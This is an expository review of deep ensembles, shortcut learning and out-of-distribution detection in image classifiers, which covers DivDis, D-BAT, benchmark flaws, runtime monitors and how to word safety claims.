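In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) made each input by joining four images, one each from MNIST, SVHN, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained 32 networks with different random seeds and tested them on each part separately, with the other three randomised. The best score any network achieved was 99.7% on MNIST, but only 50.0% to 51.2% on the other parts. All 32 networks had learned only the digit, even though the other parts could be learned. Networks trained with only one informative part reached 89.7% on SVHN, 77.4% on Fashion-MNIST and 68.7% on CIFAR-10.

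### Missing and misleading shortcuts

Shortcuts can also make ensemble members disagree. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, grouped the MNIST digits 1 to 9 into three classes and coloured them red, green or blue according to class. They trained ensembles of three small networks and tested them on uncoloured 0s, a digit absent from training. When every training digit was coloured, the members were almost fully confident but disagreed on virtually every test image. An ensemble trained without colours showed much weaker disagreement.

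This result does not conflict with the joined-image tests, because the shortcut was missing from the test images rather than misleading. The networks had learned how to classify red digits but not colourless ones, so their random initial weights had more influence on their predictions. If the 0s had been red, all the members would probably have predicted the class that was red in training. Wimmer and colleagues did not test this, but they acknowledge that members can all rely on the same shortcut.

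They also tried a subtler shortcut, a single coloured pixel in the corner. When every training image had one, the members disagreed at first but began to agree again later in training, even though they had not learned to recognise the digits well. On uncoloured images of familiar digits, the ensemble's accuracy was only 68%, compared with 97% without the shortcut. An ensemble can therefore look trustworthy or suspicious depending on how long it trained. Also, removing a shortcut from the test images does not show what happens when the shortcut points to the wrong class.

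### Digits on CIFAR-10 backgrounds

Hidayat's bachelor's thesis, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (submitted to Delft University of Technology on 25 January 2026), directly compared missing and misleading backgrounds. Each image shows an MNIST digit as a black silhouette on a CIFAR-10 photograph. Each digit class has its own set of 1 to 64 photographs, so the background alone reveals the digit during training. This shortcut becomes harder to memorise as the number of photographs per class increases.

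Hidayat trained LeNet ensembles of one, two, four and eight members and tested them under two shifts. In the shuffled test, the familiar backgrounds were reassigned among the digits, which made them misleading. In the unseen test, the backgrounds were new photographs, which removed the shortcut but also introduced unfamiliar images. The table gives accuracy on the digits:

| Backgrounds per digit | Test | One network | Eight networks |
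|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Shuffled | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| 4 | Unseen | 45.7% | 67.6% |
| 8 | Shuffled | 71.3% | 88.4% |

With four backgrounds per digit, the larger ensemble gained 21.9 percentage points when the shortcut was missing but only 4.6 when it was misleading. With eight backgrounds, it gained 17.1 points even when they were misleading, mostly from adding the second member. With 32 or more backgrounds, a single network already scored above 91%, so an ensemble had little room to improve on it.

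Hidayat also measured the background-follow rate, the share of predictions that match the class the background came from. With the smallest background sets, the rate was near 100%, and adding members did not lower it. The independently trained networks must therefore have chosen the same label on nearly every image, so disagreement between their votes could not have been used to detect the errors.

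With eight backgrounds per digit, the follow rate fell from 26.9% for a single network to 16.3% for an ensemble of eight. The ensemble's members were trained in the same way as the single network, so the fall must come from averaging. Some networks presumably predicted the background's digit on images where others predicted the correct one. The 16.3% overstates the remaining errors because it includes images whose background matched their digit, and even a perfect classifier would "follow" the background on those. The follow rate and the accuracy of 88.4% add up to 104.7%, so at least 4.7% of the images must have had a matching background.

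These gains depend heavily on the loss function. The main experiments used mean squared error instead of the usual cross-entropy. With cross-entropy and eight backgrounds per digit, the reported differences imply a shuffled accuracy of 38.2% for one network and 37.3% for eight, so ensembling did not improve accuracy. The largest gain with cross-entropy was 5.3 points, at 16 backgrounds per digit.

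A larger single network also beat a small ensemble with a similar number of weights. With 16 backgrounds, it scored 25.4 points higher than two smaller networks (95% confidence interval 7.4 to 42.5), although Hidayat had excluded runs that failed to learn the training task.

The thesis measured accuracy and the follow rate but not uncertainty, so it shows when ensembles make fewer shortcut errors, but not how many of the remaining errors a disagreement score would catch.

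### Training members to disagree

If random starts don't produce enough variety, training can encourage it directly. The Detectron tests a batch for shift by training copies of a classifier to disagree. DivDis and D-BAT, both published in 2022, use a similar idea to build classifiers that rely on different features. Both methods need labelled training images, plus unlabelled images in which the features do not always match.

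**DivDis**, the method of Lee, Yao and Finn, uses one network with several output layers, called heads. Its loss has three parts:

Loss = Σ CE(i) + λ₁ Σ MI(i, j) + λ₂ Σ KL(qᵢ ‖ q)

CE(i) is head i's cross-entropy on the labelled images. MI(i, j) is the mutual information between the predictions of heads i and j across the unlabelled images, which measures how well one head's answers predict the other's. The last part keeps each head's class proportions, qᵢ, close to the expected ones, q, so that a head can't give every unlabelled image the same label. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each part.

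Simply rewarding disagreement could produce two heads that use the same feature and give opposite answers. Mutual information avoids this. Suppose the four combinations of digit and photograph are equally common among the unlabelled images:

| Two heads | Same answer | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the digit | 100% | 0.693 |
| Both use the digit, with opposite answers | 0% | 0.693 |
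| One uses the digit, the other the photograph | 50% | 0 |

Only the last pair satisfies the objective. A person then labels a few of the images on which the heads disagree most, and the system keeps the head that classifies them best. For joined MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, one label was enough to choose the right head. DivDis scored over 75% on these images, while standard training scored about 50%.

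Lee, Yao and Finn compared DivDis with an ordinary two-member ensemble on photographs of birds, using a training set that showed waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land. On the worst-performing combination of bird and background, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy and the ordinary ensemble 34.8%. Using labels to pick the better member of the ordinary ensemble raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, because neither member had learned to ignore the background.

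**D-BAT**, the method of Pagliardini and colleagues, trains separate networks one after another. The first trains normally. The second minimises its usual loss on the labelled images plus a constant α times an agreement penalty on the unlabelled ones. For two classes, the penalty on an image is:

A = −log[p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities for classes 0 and 1. The expression in brackets is the chance that labels drawn from the two predictions would differ. The penalty is 3.92 if both networks assign 99% probability to the same class, and 0.02 if they assign it to different classes. The second network still has to classify the labelled images correctly, so the easiest way to reduce the penalty may be to learn the other feature.

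The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary network and of the better D-BAT network, chosen by validation accuracy. The unlabelled images came either from the test distribution or from other classes of the same datasets.

| Training images | Ordinary network | D-BAT, test distribution | D-BAT, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST halves | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 halves | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |

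The improvement on CIFAR-10 is much smaller when the unlabelled photographs contain no cars or trucks. On microscope images from an unfamiliar hospital, a two-member D-BAT ensemble reached 91.9% with unlabelled images from that hospital and 85.9% with unlabelled images from another one, compared with 80.9% for an ordinary ensemble.

Pagliardini and colleagues also measured uncertainty, by training ensembles of four models on five CIFAR-10 classes and testing them on CIFAR-100. The ordinary ensemble's confidence was above 0.9 on many of these unfamiliar images, while the D-BAT ensemble's was below 0.7 on most of them. Accuracy on the familiar classes was almost the same, at 92% and 91.2%. However, the comparison favours D-BAT, because only D-BAT trained on unlabelled images from the other five CIFAR-10 classes, which show unfamiliar objects in a similar style.

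### What the unlabelled images must contain

Neither method can separate two features that always occur together. If every unlabelled 0 appears with a car, a network that recognises digits and one that recognises vehicles give the same answers, so a penalty for agreement can't favour either. Pagliardini and colleagues' proof that D-BAT learns a different feature assumes that the unlabelled data contain the combinations missing from the training data. They also warn that if the unlabelled images are easy to tell apart from the training images, the second network can learn that difference instead and change its answers only on the unlabelled images.

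Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, varied how often the digit gave the correct label in the unlabelled images. D-BAT worked best when the digit was always wrong, and DivDis worked best when it was right half the time. At other rates, accuracy dropped by up to 30 percentage points, and for both methods it fell to near chance as the digit came closer to always being right.

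The difference comes from the methods' objectives. If the digit and the photograph always conflict, each perfectly predicts the other, so DivDis penalises the pair of heads it is meant to find. If they match half the time, D-BAT still pushes the second network to disagree on a 0 above a car, where both features correctly indicate a car. To choose between the methods, an engineer would need to know roughly how often the shortcut fails, but the shortcut may be unknown.

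Adding more members did not solve this. Benoit and colleagues proved that even a very large set of classifiers can meet a diversity requirement on the new images while none of them does better than guessing. In practice, they found no meaningful improvement beyond two classifiers. The choice of network design and pretraining mattered more. Using the second-best combination instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points.

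Other methods don't need separate unlabelled data. Teney and colleagues penalise pairs of classifiers whose outputs respond to the same changes in the input, and measure this overlap by the dot product of the classifiers' gradients. With 32 classifiers, the best scores on the four-part images were 95.6% for MNIST, 81.8% for SVHN, 69.2% for Fashion-MNIST and 61.1% for CIFAR-10. Someone must still choose the classifier that uses the right part, because each of the four parts predicts the training labels.

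*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) encourages members to disagree on hard examples from the training set, which made the approach practical for ImageNet. This could expose a shortcut if the training data contains a few exceptions to it, but not if it contains none. For example, if members recognize cows by the grass around them, a cow on sand would probably be a hard example.

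*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) makes its own shifted data by blurring each training image with a probability of 30%, then trains several heads to classify the clean images correctly and disagree on the blurred ones. This may help detect images that differ from the training data in a similar way. But a blurred cow is still on grass, so blurring alone does not separate the animal from its background.

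Uncertainty is also a poor guide to the missing combinations. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) examines systems that choose which images to label by how uncertain the model is about them. If the model has learned a shortcut, it can be highly confident on the images where the shortcut fails, so the system doesn't select the examples that would correct it. In the cow and camel example, it might never select an image of a cow in the desert.

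## What a result on small images can support in a safety claim

Engineers usually have to write a safety case before a safety-critical system goes into use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes this as documented evidence, linked by a chain of arguments, that the system meets its safety requirements in a specified environment. An experiment on MNIST or CIFAR-10 can be part of that evidence, but how much it supports depends on the claim being made.

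| Claim | Evidence needed | What the small datasets supply |
|---|---|---|
| The score rose under this perturbation | The same images with and without the change, over repeated trainings | Nearly everything |
| The score detects this kind of shift in this kind of model | Several networks and datasets, real examples of the shift, and false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold | Part of it |
| The score detects unforeseen shifts | Tests on many kinds of shift that played no role in designing or tuning the method | Mostly counterexamples |
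| The score makes a deployed system safe | Failure rates in real use, the frequency of shift, and a safe response to each alarm | Almost nothing |

### A score rose under one perturbation

CIFAR-10 is enough to test the claim that five ResNet-18 networks disagree more when an experimenter blurs the CIFAR-10 test images by a stated amount, provided that the experimenter repeats the training several times and keeps the ensemble the same size. The images don't need to resemble pictures from a real camera, because the claim is only about these images.

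Defects in the datasets can still distort the measurement. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten popular datasets for wrong labels. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels by comparing them with a network's predictions, and five people checked each one. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. They found 15 wrong labels among MNIST's 10,000 test images and 54 among CIFAR-10's 10,000. Fashion-MNIST was not among the ten datasets.

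Few test labels are wrong, but good classifiers also make few errors. A classifier with 99.7% accuracy on MNIST makes 30 apparent errors, and wrong labels could account for half of them. At 97.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, wrong labels could account for nearly a quarter of the errors. This matters most in studies of confident mistakes. If all five ensemble members confidently give the right answer to a mislabelled image, their answer will count as a shared error that the ensemble failed to flag.

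Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the models that Northcutt and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10. But with correct labels, the smaller network VGG-11 would overtake the larger VGG-19 if the share of originally mislabelled images rose by just 5%.

CIFAR-10 also has test images that nearly repeat training images. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, used a network's internal features to find the training image closest to each test image, then inspected the closest pairs by eye. They found 286 test images with a duplicate in the training set and 39 with a duplicate elsewhere in the test set, together 3.25% of the test set. Most pairs were versions of the same photograph with different cropping, colour or scaling. A 110-layer ResNet had an error rate of 0% on the test images with training duplicates and 5.3% on the full test set. When Barz and Denzler replaced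 the duplicates with new images, error rates rose by 0.41 percentage points on average, and only two of the six networks changed places in the ranking.

Duplicates should also make an ensemble look slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images, because its members will tend to agree on pictures that nearly match ones they were trained on. The effect on AUROC is probably tiny. If an ensemble scores 0.933 against house numbers, and every duplicate gets a lower uncertainty score than every house number, removing the duplicates would lower the AUROC to 0.931.

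Repeated use of the same test images is harder to correct for. Researchers have compared designs on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images for well over a decade, and some of the winners may suit those images by luck. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this by collecting a new test set, CIFAR-10.1, from the same source of tiny web images. Accuracy fell by 4 to 10 percentage points across a broad range of networks. But the networks that scored best on the old images also scored best on the new ones and generally lost less. Lucky selection would produce the opposite pattern, so the drop is more likely to come from small differences in how the two sets were collected.

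That check covered accuracy, but detection studies reuse their out-of-distribution datasets just as heavily. Many papers use SVHN as the test for CIFAR-10, and a new set of CIFAR-10 images can't show whether detection scores are overfitted to SVHN.

### One kind of shift in one kind of model

A claim that a score detects blur in ResNets covers networks and images that nobody tested. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained with different strategies. Their average detection performance across 21 detection methods and eight foreign datasets varied, and their accuracy on familiar images did not reliably predict it. A claim about "ResNet-50" is therefore too broad unless it names the training recipe. A safety claim also needs to state the network size, because disagreement shrinks as networks grow, and the dataset, because the best method on MNIST was not the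 best on CIFAR-10.

It is also hard to decide which shifts count as the same kind. Software generates the blur and fog in CIFAR-10-C, while a photo from a real camera may combine blur with glare, compression and a new viewpoint. Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to synthetic changes transferred little or not at all to natural ones. They measured accuracy, so their result doesn't show whether uncertainty scores transfer any better, but it means that a good result on CIFAR-10-C can't replace a test on natural shift.

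CIFAR-10.1 provides a natural shift at small scale, but even results on it are a weak guide to other natural shifts. In the batch tests by Ginsberg and colleagues, disagreement among five networks worked far better than one network's probabilities on CIFAR-10.1, but far worse on lymph-node images from a new hospital. A team that chose its monitor using CIFAR-10.1 would have picked the one that nearly always failed on the hospital images. WILDS, a benchmark collection published in 2021, makes it easier to test on natural shifts, including those between hospitals, wildlife cameras and regions of the world.

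### Ensembles outside the small datasets

Some studies of larger images do support ensembles. In *Leveraging Uncertainty from Deep Learning for Trustworthy Materials Discovery Workflows*, Zhang, Kailkhura and Han (2020) trained 16 networks to recognise 30 production lots of an explosive from electron-microscope images. After a filament change, the microscope's images looked slightly different even though the brightness and contrast settings were the same, and the ensemble's accuracy on one lot fell from 89.5% to 70.9%.

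Entropy from a single network or from dropout hardly distinguished the new images from the old ones. The ensemble's entropy did much better, so an ensemble can detect a natural shift that other methods miss. Zhang and colleagues also used CIFAR-10 photographs as foreign images, and the ensemble detected those almost perfectly. An engineer who had tested only with these photographs would have had far too much confidence in the alarm, because the filament change was a much subtler shift. However, the study doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement among the networks, because its score was total uncertainty and the ensemble was also more accurate than the single network across all the lots, at 95.3% against 92.3%.

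Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026) measured disagreement directly in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*. They trained three networks to outline brain tumours in MRI scans, using the same training scans but different random seeds. They then degraded 271 held-out scans with noise, blur, contrast changes and a bias field (a smooth variation in brightness across the image).

Under the strongest bias field, a single network's average uncertainty rose by about 5%, although its calibration error rose by 25%. Disagreement among the ensemble's members rose by 23% under the same bias field and by 31% under the strongest blur. Shet and colleagues conclude that disagreement is the more sensitive indicator of corruption in a scan.

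The percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because disagreement here is a variance, which grows with the square of the differences between members. If every member's distance from the average grows by 11%, the variance grows by 23%. Measured by distance, disagreement still responded about twice as strongly as the single network's uncertainty, but not four or five times as strongly, as the percentages suggest.

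A rise in the average also doesn't show how many degraded scans an alarm would catch. That depends on how much disagreement varies between ordinary scans, which the percentages leave out. The damage was also mild, since the overlap between the predicted and true tumour regions, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.900 to 0.882 for the single network. Disagreement became slightly worse at locating errors within a scan as the corruption grew. The study therefore extends the weakest claim, that disagreement rises under a known perturbation, to a large medical network, but gives less support to the claim that disagreement detects the shift.

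*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested a BART language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was 96.3% accurate on familiar sentence pairs. They set the detection threshold so that 95% of familiar pairs passed as familiar, then tried pairs from two other datasets. More than 95% of the pairs from one dataset and 92% from the other also passed, so the detector did no better than chance on the first and barely better on the second.

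Some of those missed alarms may be harmless. The first dataset, SNLI, uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model could be confident and right. The experiment also used only one network's uncertainty, so we don't know whether separately trained language models would have disagreed on these sentences. We can't infer that from a CIFAR-10 result, because the networks, inputs and shifts are all different.

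### Shifts that nobody foresaw

No test set can represent every shift that might occur, so a claim about unforeseen shifts can only rest on success across many different kinds. In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues built a benchmark called BROAD to test for this breadth. It uses ImageNet as the familiar data and adds twelve datasets with five kinds of shift: new classes, adversarial changes (small alterations designed to fool a network), computer-generated images, corruptions, and photographs that show two ImageNet classes at once. In the last kind, a picture of a knife beside a hat has two correct labels, but a security system that answers "hat" has dangerously missed the knife.

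The table gives AUROCs for four scores computed on a Vision Transformer, a widely used design for image networks:

| Score | New classes | Adversarial | Generated | Corrupted | Two classes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.906 | 0.585 | 0.648 | 0.786 | 0.719 | 0.729 |
| ViM (features and logits) | 0.958 | 0.569 | 0.610 | 0.798 | 0.685 | 0.724 |
| Feature distance, all layers | 0.892 | 0.856 | 0.725 | 0.956 | 0.261 | 0.738 |
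| Eight scores combined | 0.950 | 0.827 | 0.785 | 0.928 | 0.733 | 0.844 |

Guille-Escuret and colleagues found that every existing method they tested did poorly on at least one kind of shift. ViM was among the best at detecting new classes, which is the usual test, but was close to chance on adversarial changes. Feature distance was excellent at detecting corruptions but rated photographs containing objects from two classes as more normal than ordinary photographs. The researchers conclude that such methods reliably detect only the kinds of unusual input that their designers anticipated.

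The bottom row of the table shows the method BROAD proposes. It learns which combinations of the eight scores are usual for correctly classified images and flags an image whose combination is unusual, even if each score alone looks normal. BROAD calls this an ensemble, but it combines several scores from one network, so the paper gives no direct evidence about deep ensembles. It does show that an average over familiar benchmarks can hide a complete failure on another kind of shift.

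They chose ImageNet partly because earlier researchers had criticised CIFAR-10 and similar datasets as too simple. OpenOOD, a standard set of detection benchmarks, has also moved away from simpler datasets. Its first version included MNIST as a training dataset. Version 1.5 (2023) trains classifiers on CIFAR and ImageNet and keeps MNIST only as a far-OOD test for the CIFAR classifiers.

Li and colleagues go further and argue that better benchmarks can't solve the problem. Detecting a shift means determining whether an image came from a different distribution than the training data, but a classifier's uncertainty is only about which of its labels to give. A network trained to tell cars from trucks doesn't have to learn what distinguishes either from a dog. If a dog shares the features that mark trucks, the network will confidently classify it as a truck.

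They extend the argument to epistemic uncertainty, including that of ensembles. As training data grows, fewer settings of the weights remain plausible. With unlimited data from the training source, only one would remain and epistemic uncertainty would vanish, even though unfamiliar images would still exist. They illustrate this by fitting a Bayesian final layer on a fixed network to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, the model got worse at detecting unfamiliar images, and its performance approached that of a single setting of the weights.

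Unlimited data would determine a single setting of the weights for that final layer, but not for every network. In Izmailov and colleagues' Bayesian networks, for example, the weights on MNIST's border pixels remained uncertain, and more images with the same black border could not determine them. In Fellaji and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, more data did not reliably reduce disagreement.

Ensembles therefore need not become useless as the amount of data grows. The main point of Li and colleagues still holds despite this objection, because disagreement depends on whether the training images determined the networks' response to an input, which can differ from whether the input is new. If all the networks have learned the same shortcut, they can fully agree on an image from an entirely new source.

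### Errors or unfamiliar inputs as the target

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss the classifier's errors on familiar ones, and it could flag images that the classifier gets right. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor should instead aim to reject the classifier's wrong predictions.

One study measured the difference between detecting foreign images and detecting a classifier's errors. It used two network designs trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and combined each familiar test set with new classes, altered images or adversarial attacks to make 54 test cases. Because the foreign images were known, the study could simulate a flawless detector that rejected all of them and nothing else. This detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most of the cases with new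 classes, and a larger share under altered images and attacks.

The detector also rejected correct predictions. Brightening CIFAR-10 images by a factor of two lowered a ResNet-34's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A monitor that rejected every brightened image would discard about four correct predictions for each wrong one.

Missing 7% of errors sounds tolerable, but the figure depends on how many foreign images the test contains. Take a classifier with 93.7% accuracy on familiar images, and count every prediction on a foreign image as an error:

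| Familiar images | Foreign images | Errors on familiar images | Errors on foreign images | Errors caught by a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 630 | 10,000 | 94% |
| 9,900 | 100 | 624 | 100 | 14% |

If only 1% of images are foreign, the flawless detector misses 86% of the errors. Most benchmark tests use something like the even mixture in the top row, which makes it look as if detecting foreign images would catch nearly all errors.

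Which method looks best also depends on what it is meant to detect. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors and found that they ranked differently at detecting unfamiliar images than at detecting errors. But on ImageNet, Guille-Escuret and colleagues found that methods that were good at detecting corruptions and attacks were also good at detecting the errors these caused. They suggest there may be no need to sacrifice one goal for the other.

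However, their test left out the cases where the two goals conflict, which are correct predictions on shifted images and errors on normal ones. It compared only misclassified shifted images with correctly classified normal ones, so it is not surprising that the same methods did well on both goals.

The evidence for a system's safety is gathered under stated conditions and no longer guarantees safety outside them. Unfamiliar inputs are therefore worth detecting even though, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* acknowledges, they are not necessarily unsafe. A car tested only in daylight may drive perfectly well at night, but its engineers would still want to know when it is dark, because their measured error rates no longer apply.

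Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, with Guérin among the authors, now recommend using both kinds of monitor. They tested the idea on a network that locates the runway in pictures taken during landing. An input monitor checked each picture's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges against the training pictures. An error monitor checked whether the network's final-layer values fell within the range seen for correct detections. The table gives percentages of all the pictures in each test:

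| Pictures | Wrong predictions | Input monitor: wrong / correct predictions rejected | Error monitor: wrong / correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20.2 | 4.1 / 15.0 | 4.0 / 6.6 |
| Medium fog | 26.1 | 19.9 / 58.7 | 5.7 / 8.6 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0 / 13.4 | 6.2 / 10.8 |
| Medium noise | 60.0 | 60.0 / 40.0 | 3.7 / 14.6 |

On unaltered pictures, the two monitors caught mostly different errors, and together they caught 7.1 of the 20.2 percentage points of error. On noisy pictures, the error monitor missed almost every error, and the input monitor caught them all, but only by rejecting every picture. Rejecting every picture may be the right response to a broken camera if the aircraft has another way to land.

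Adding a third monitor, which checked the aircraft's position and angle, raised the errors caught on unaltered pictures to 9.7 points. The three together also rejected pictures in which the network had located the runway correctly, and these made up 31.1% of all pictures. Dario and colleagues say such losses are too high for use in safety-critical systems.

They classify ensemble uncertainty as a way of monitoring errors, because it comes from the networks' outputs and not from the image alone. A score that triggers an alarm doesn't show whether the image is unusual or the networks have misclassified an ordinary one. By this reasoning, a study that proposes ensemble uncertainty as a safety monitor should report how many wrong predictions the monitor catches, including those on ordinary images. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) likewise argues that detecting wrong predictions and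 detecting unusual images should not be assessed separately, and proposes measures that combine the two.

### From a detector to a safe system

A safe system needs a low rate of harmful failures in actual use, and 10,000 test images can't establish a very low rate. If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it handles 10,000 representative images without a failure is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. A test with no failures therefore rules out failure rates above about 0.03% with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out lower ones.

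If a model makes no errors on 10,000 representative images, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.03% (the 95% upper confidence limit). At that rate, a system that processes a million images a day would fail 300 times a day. Ruling out rates above one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million representative images without a failure. MNIST's test set can't be used to establish even the 0.03% limit, because about 0.15% of its labels are wrong, which is five times that limit.

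The standard CIFAR-10-C contains 750,000 images, but they are 75 altered versions of each of 10,000 photographs, so the results on them are far from independent. More importantly, representative test images must come from the conditions in which the system will work. Small web photographs of ships don't represent what a harbour camera records, however many there are.

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that shift detectors have the same problem. An engineer may add a detector because test images can't establish that the classifier is safe, but the evidence that the detector works also comes from test images. That evidence can't set tight limits on the detector's error either.

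Rare shifts also make most alarms false. Suppose a detector catches 95% of shifted inputs, raises a false alarm on 5% of normal ones, and 1% of inputs are shifted. Among 10,000 inputs:

1. 100 are shifted, and the detector flags 95 of them.
2. 9,900 are normal, and the detector flags 495 of them.
3. Of the 590 alarms, 95 are correct, or about 16%.

If 1% of inputs were shifted, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1% for half of the alarms to be correct. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, the deep ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 raised false alarms on 19.9% of normal images when it caught 95% of the house numbers. At that rate, fewer than 5% of its alarms would be correct. A person who has to check every alarm might soon stop taking them seriously.

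Whether an alarm improves safety also depends on how the system can respond. A factory inspection line can stop while someone checks a doubtful part. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* points out that a self-driving car on a highway can't pause its vision until the images look familiar again. If the car has no safe fallback, a better detector may not prevent any accidents. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* criticises researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, and notes that most studies don't follow the effects of an error beyond the machine-learning component.

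Training a classifier to flag unfamiliar images can make it less useful. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-10 images and to give uncertain predictions on a separate set of unrelated images. It became better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on shifted images of the familiar classes fell by more than ten percentage points. That would be a poor tradeoff for a system that mostly has to handle bad weather and rarely has to handle new objects.

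### What small benchmarks do well

Networks train much faster on small images than on medical images. Each network in the brain-tumour study took about 29 hours to train, so three took about 87 hours. Shet and colleagues limited the ensemble to three for this reason, and they compared it with the single network on only one split of the data. The fastest published CIFAR-10 recipe takes 3.29 seconds per network, so it could train about 19,000 ensembles of five in the same 87 hours. Researchers using small images can therefore repeat an experiment until random variation is negligible, and change one setting at a time to see which settings matter.

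Small images also let an experimenter identify the cause of a result. In images that join a digit to a photograph, the experimenter decides which half predicts the label and can then show which half the networks used. In hospital scans, a shift between two sites may involve the scanner, the staff and the patients at once. The finding that Bayesian networks respond randomly to border pixels began with a feature of MNIST that anyone can check, and it led to predictions about which corruptions would do the most harm.

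Small datasets are especially good for refuting general claims, since one clear exception is enough. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and tested it on dogs. The dogs' internal features overlapped so heavily with the cats' that a standard distance score had an AUROC of 0.537. This small experiment refutes the claim that unfamiliar objects always produce unfamiliar features.

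Failure on MNIST refutes a claim about ensembles in general, but it doesn't prove that a particular ensemble will fail on medical scans, because members that agree on MNIST's simple digits may still differ on harder images. It makes sense to use these datasets to learn how methods work and discard those that fail for reasons likely to recur, then test the rest on data from the intended system.

### Wording a defensible claim

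A defensible claim names the score, the networks, the training recipe and the perturbation. It gives a detection rate at a threshold chosen beforehand, reports errors as well as unfamiliar images, and includes a single network of equal accuracy for comparison. With letters in place of the results, a claim from a CIFAR-10 experiment might read:

> We trained five ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with the published recipe and repeated the experiment R times. The members' mutual information separated test images with Gaussian noise of strength 3 from unaltered ones with an AUROC of A (95% interval B to C). We set a threshold on separate images to flag 5% of unaltered ones. It flagged D% of the noisy images, E% of the wrong predictions on noisy images and F% of the wrong predictions on unaltered images. The entropy of one larger network with the same accuracy on unaltered images flagged G%, H%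 and I% of the same three groups. These results apply to this noise, these networks and this training recipe. We have not tested other shifts, or whether acting on these flags would make any system safer.
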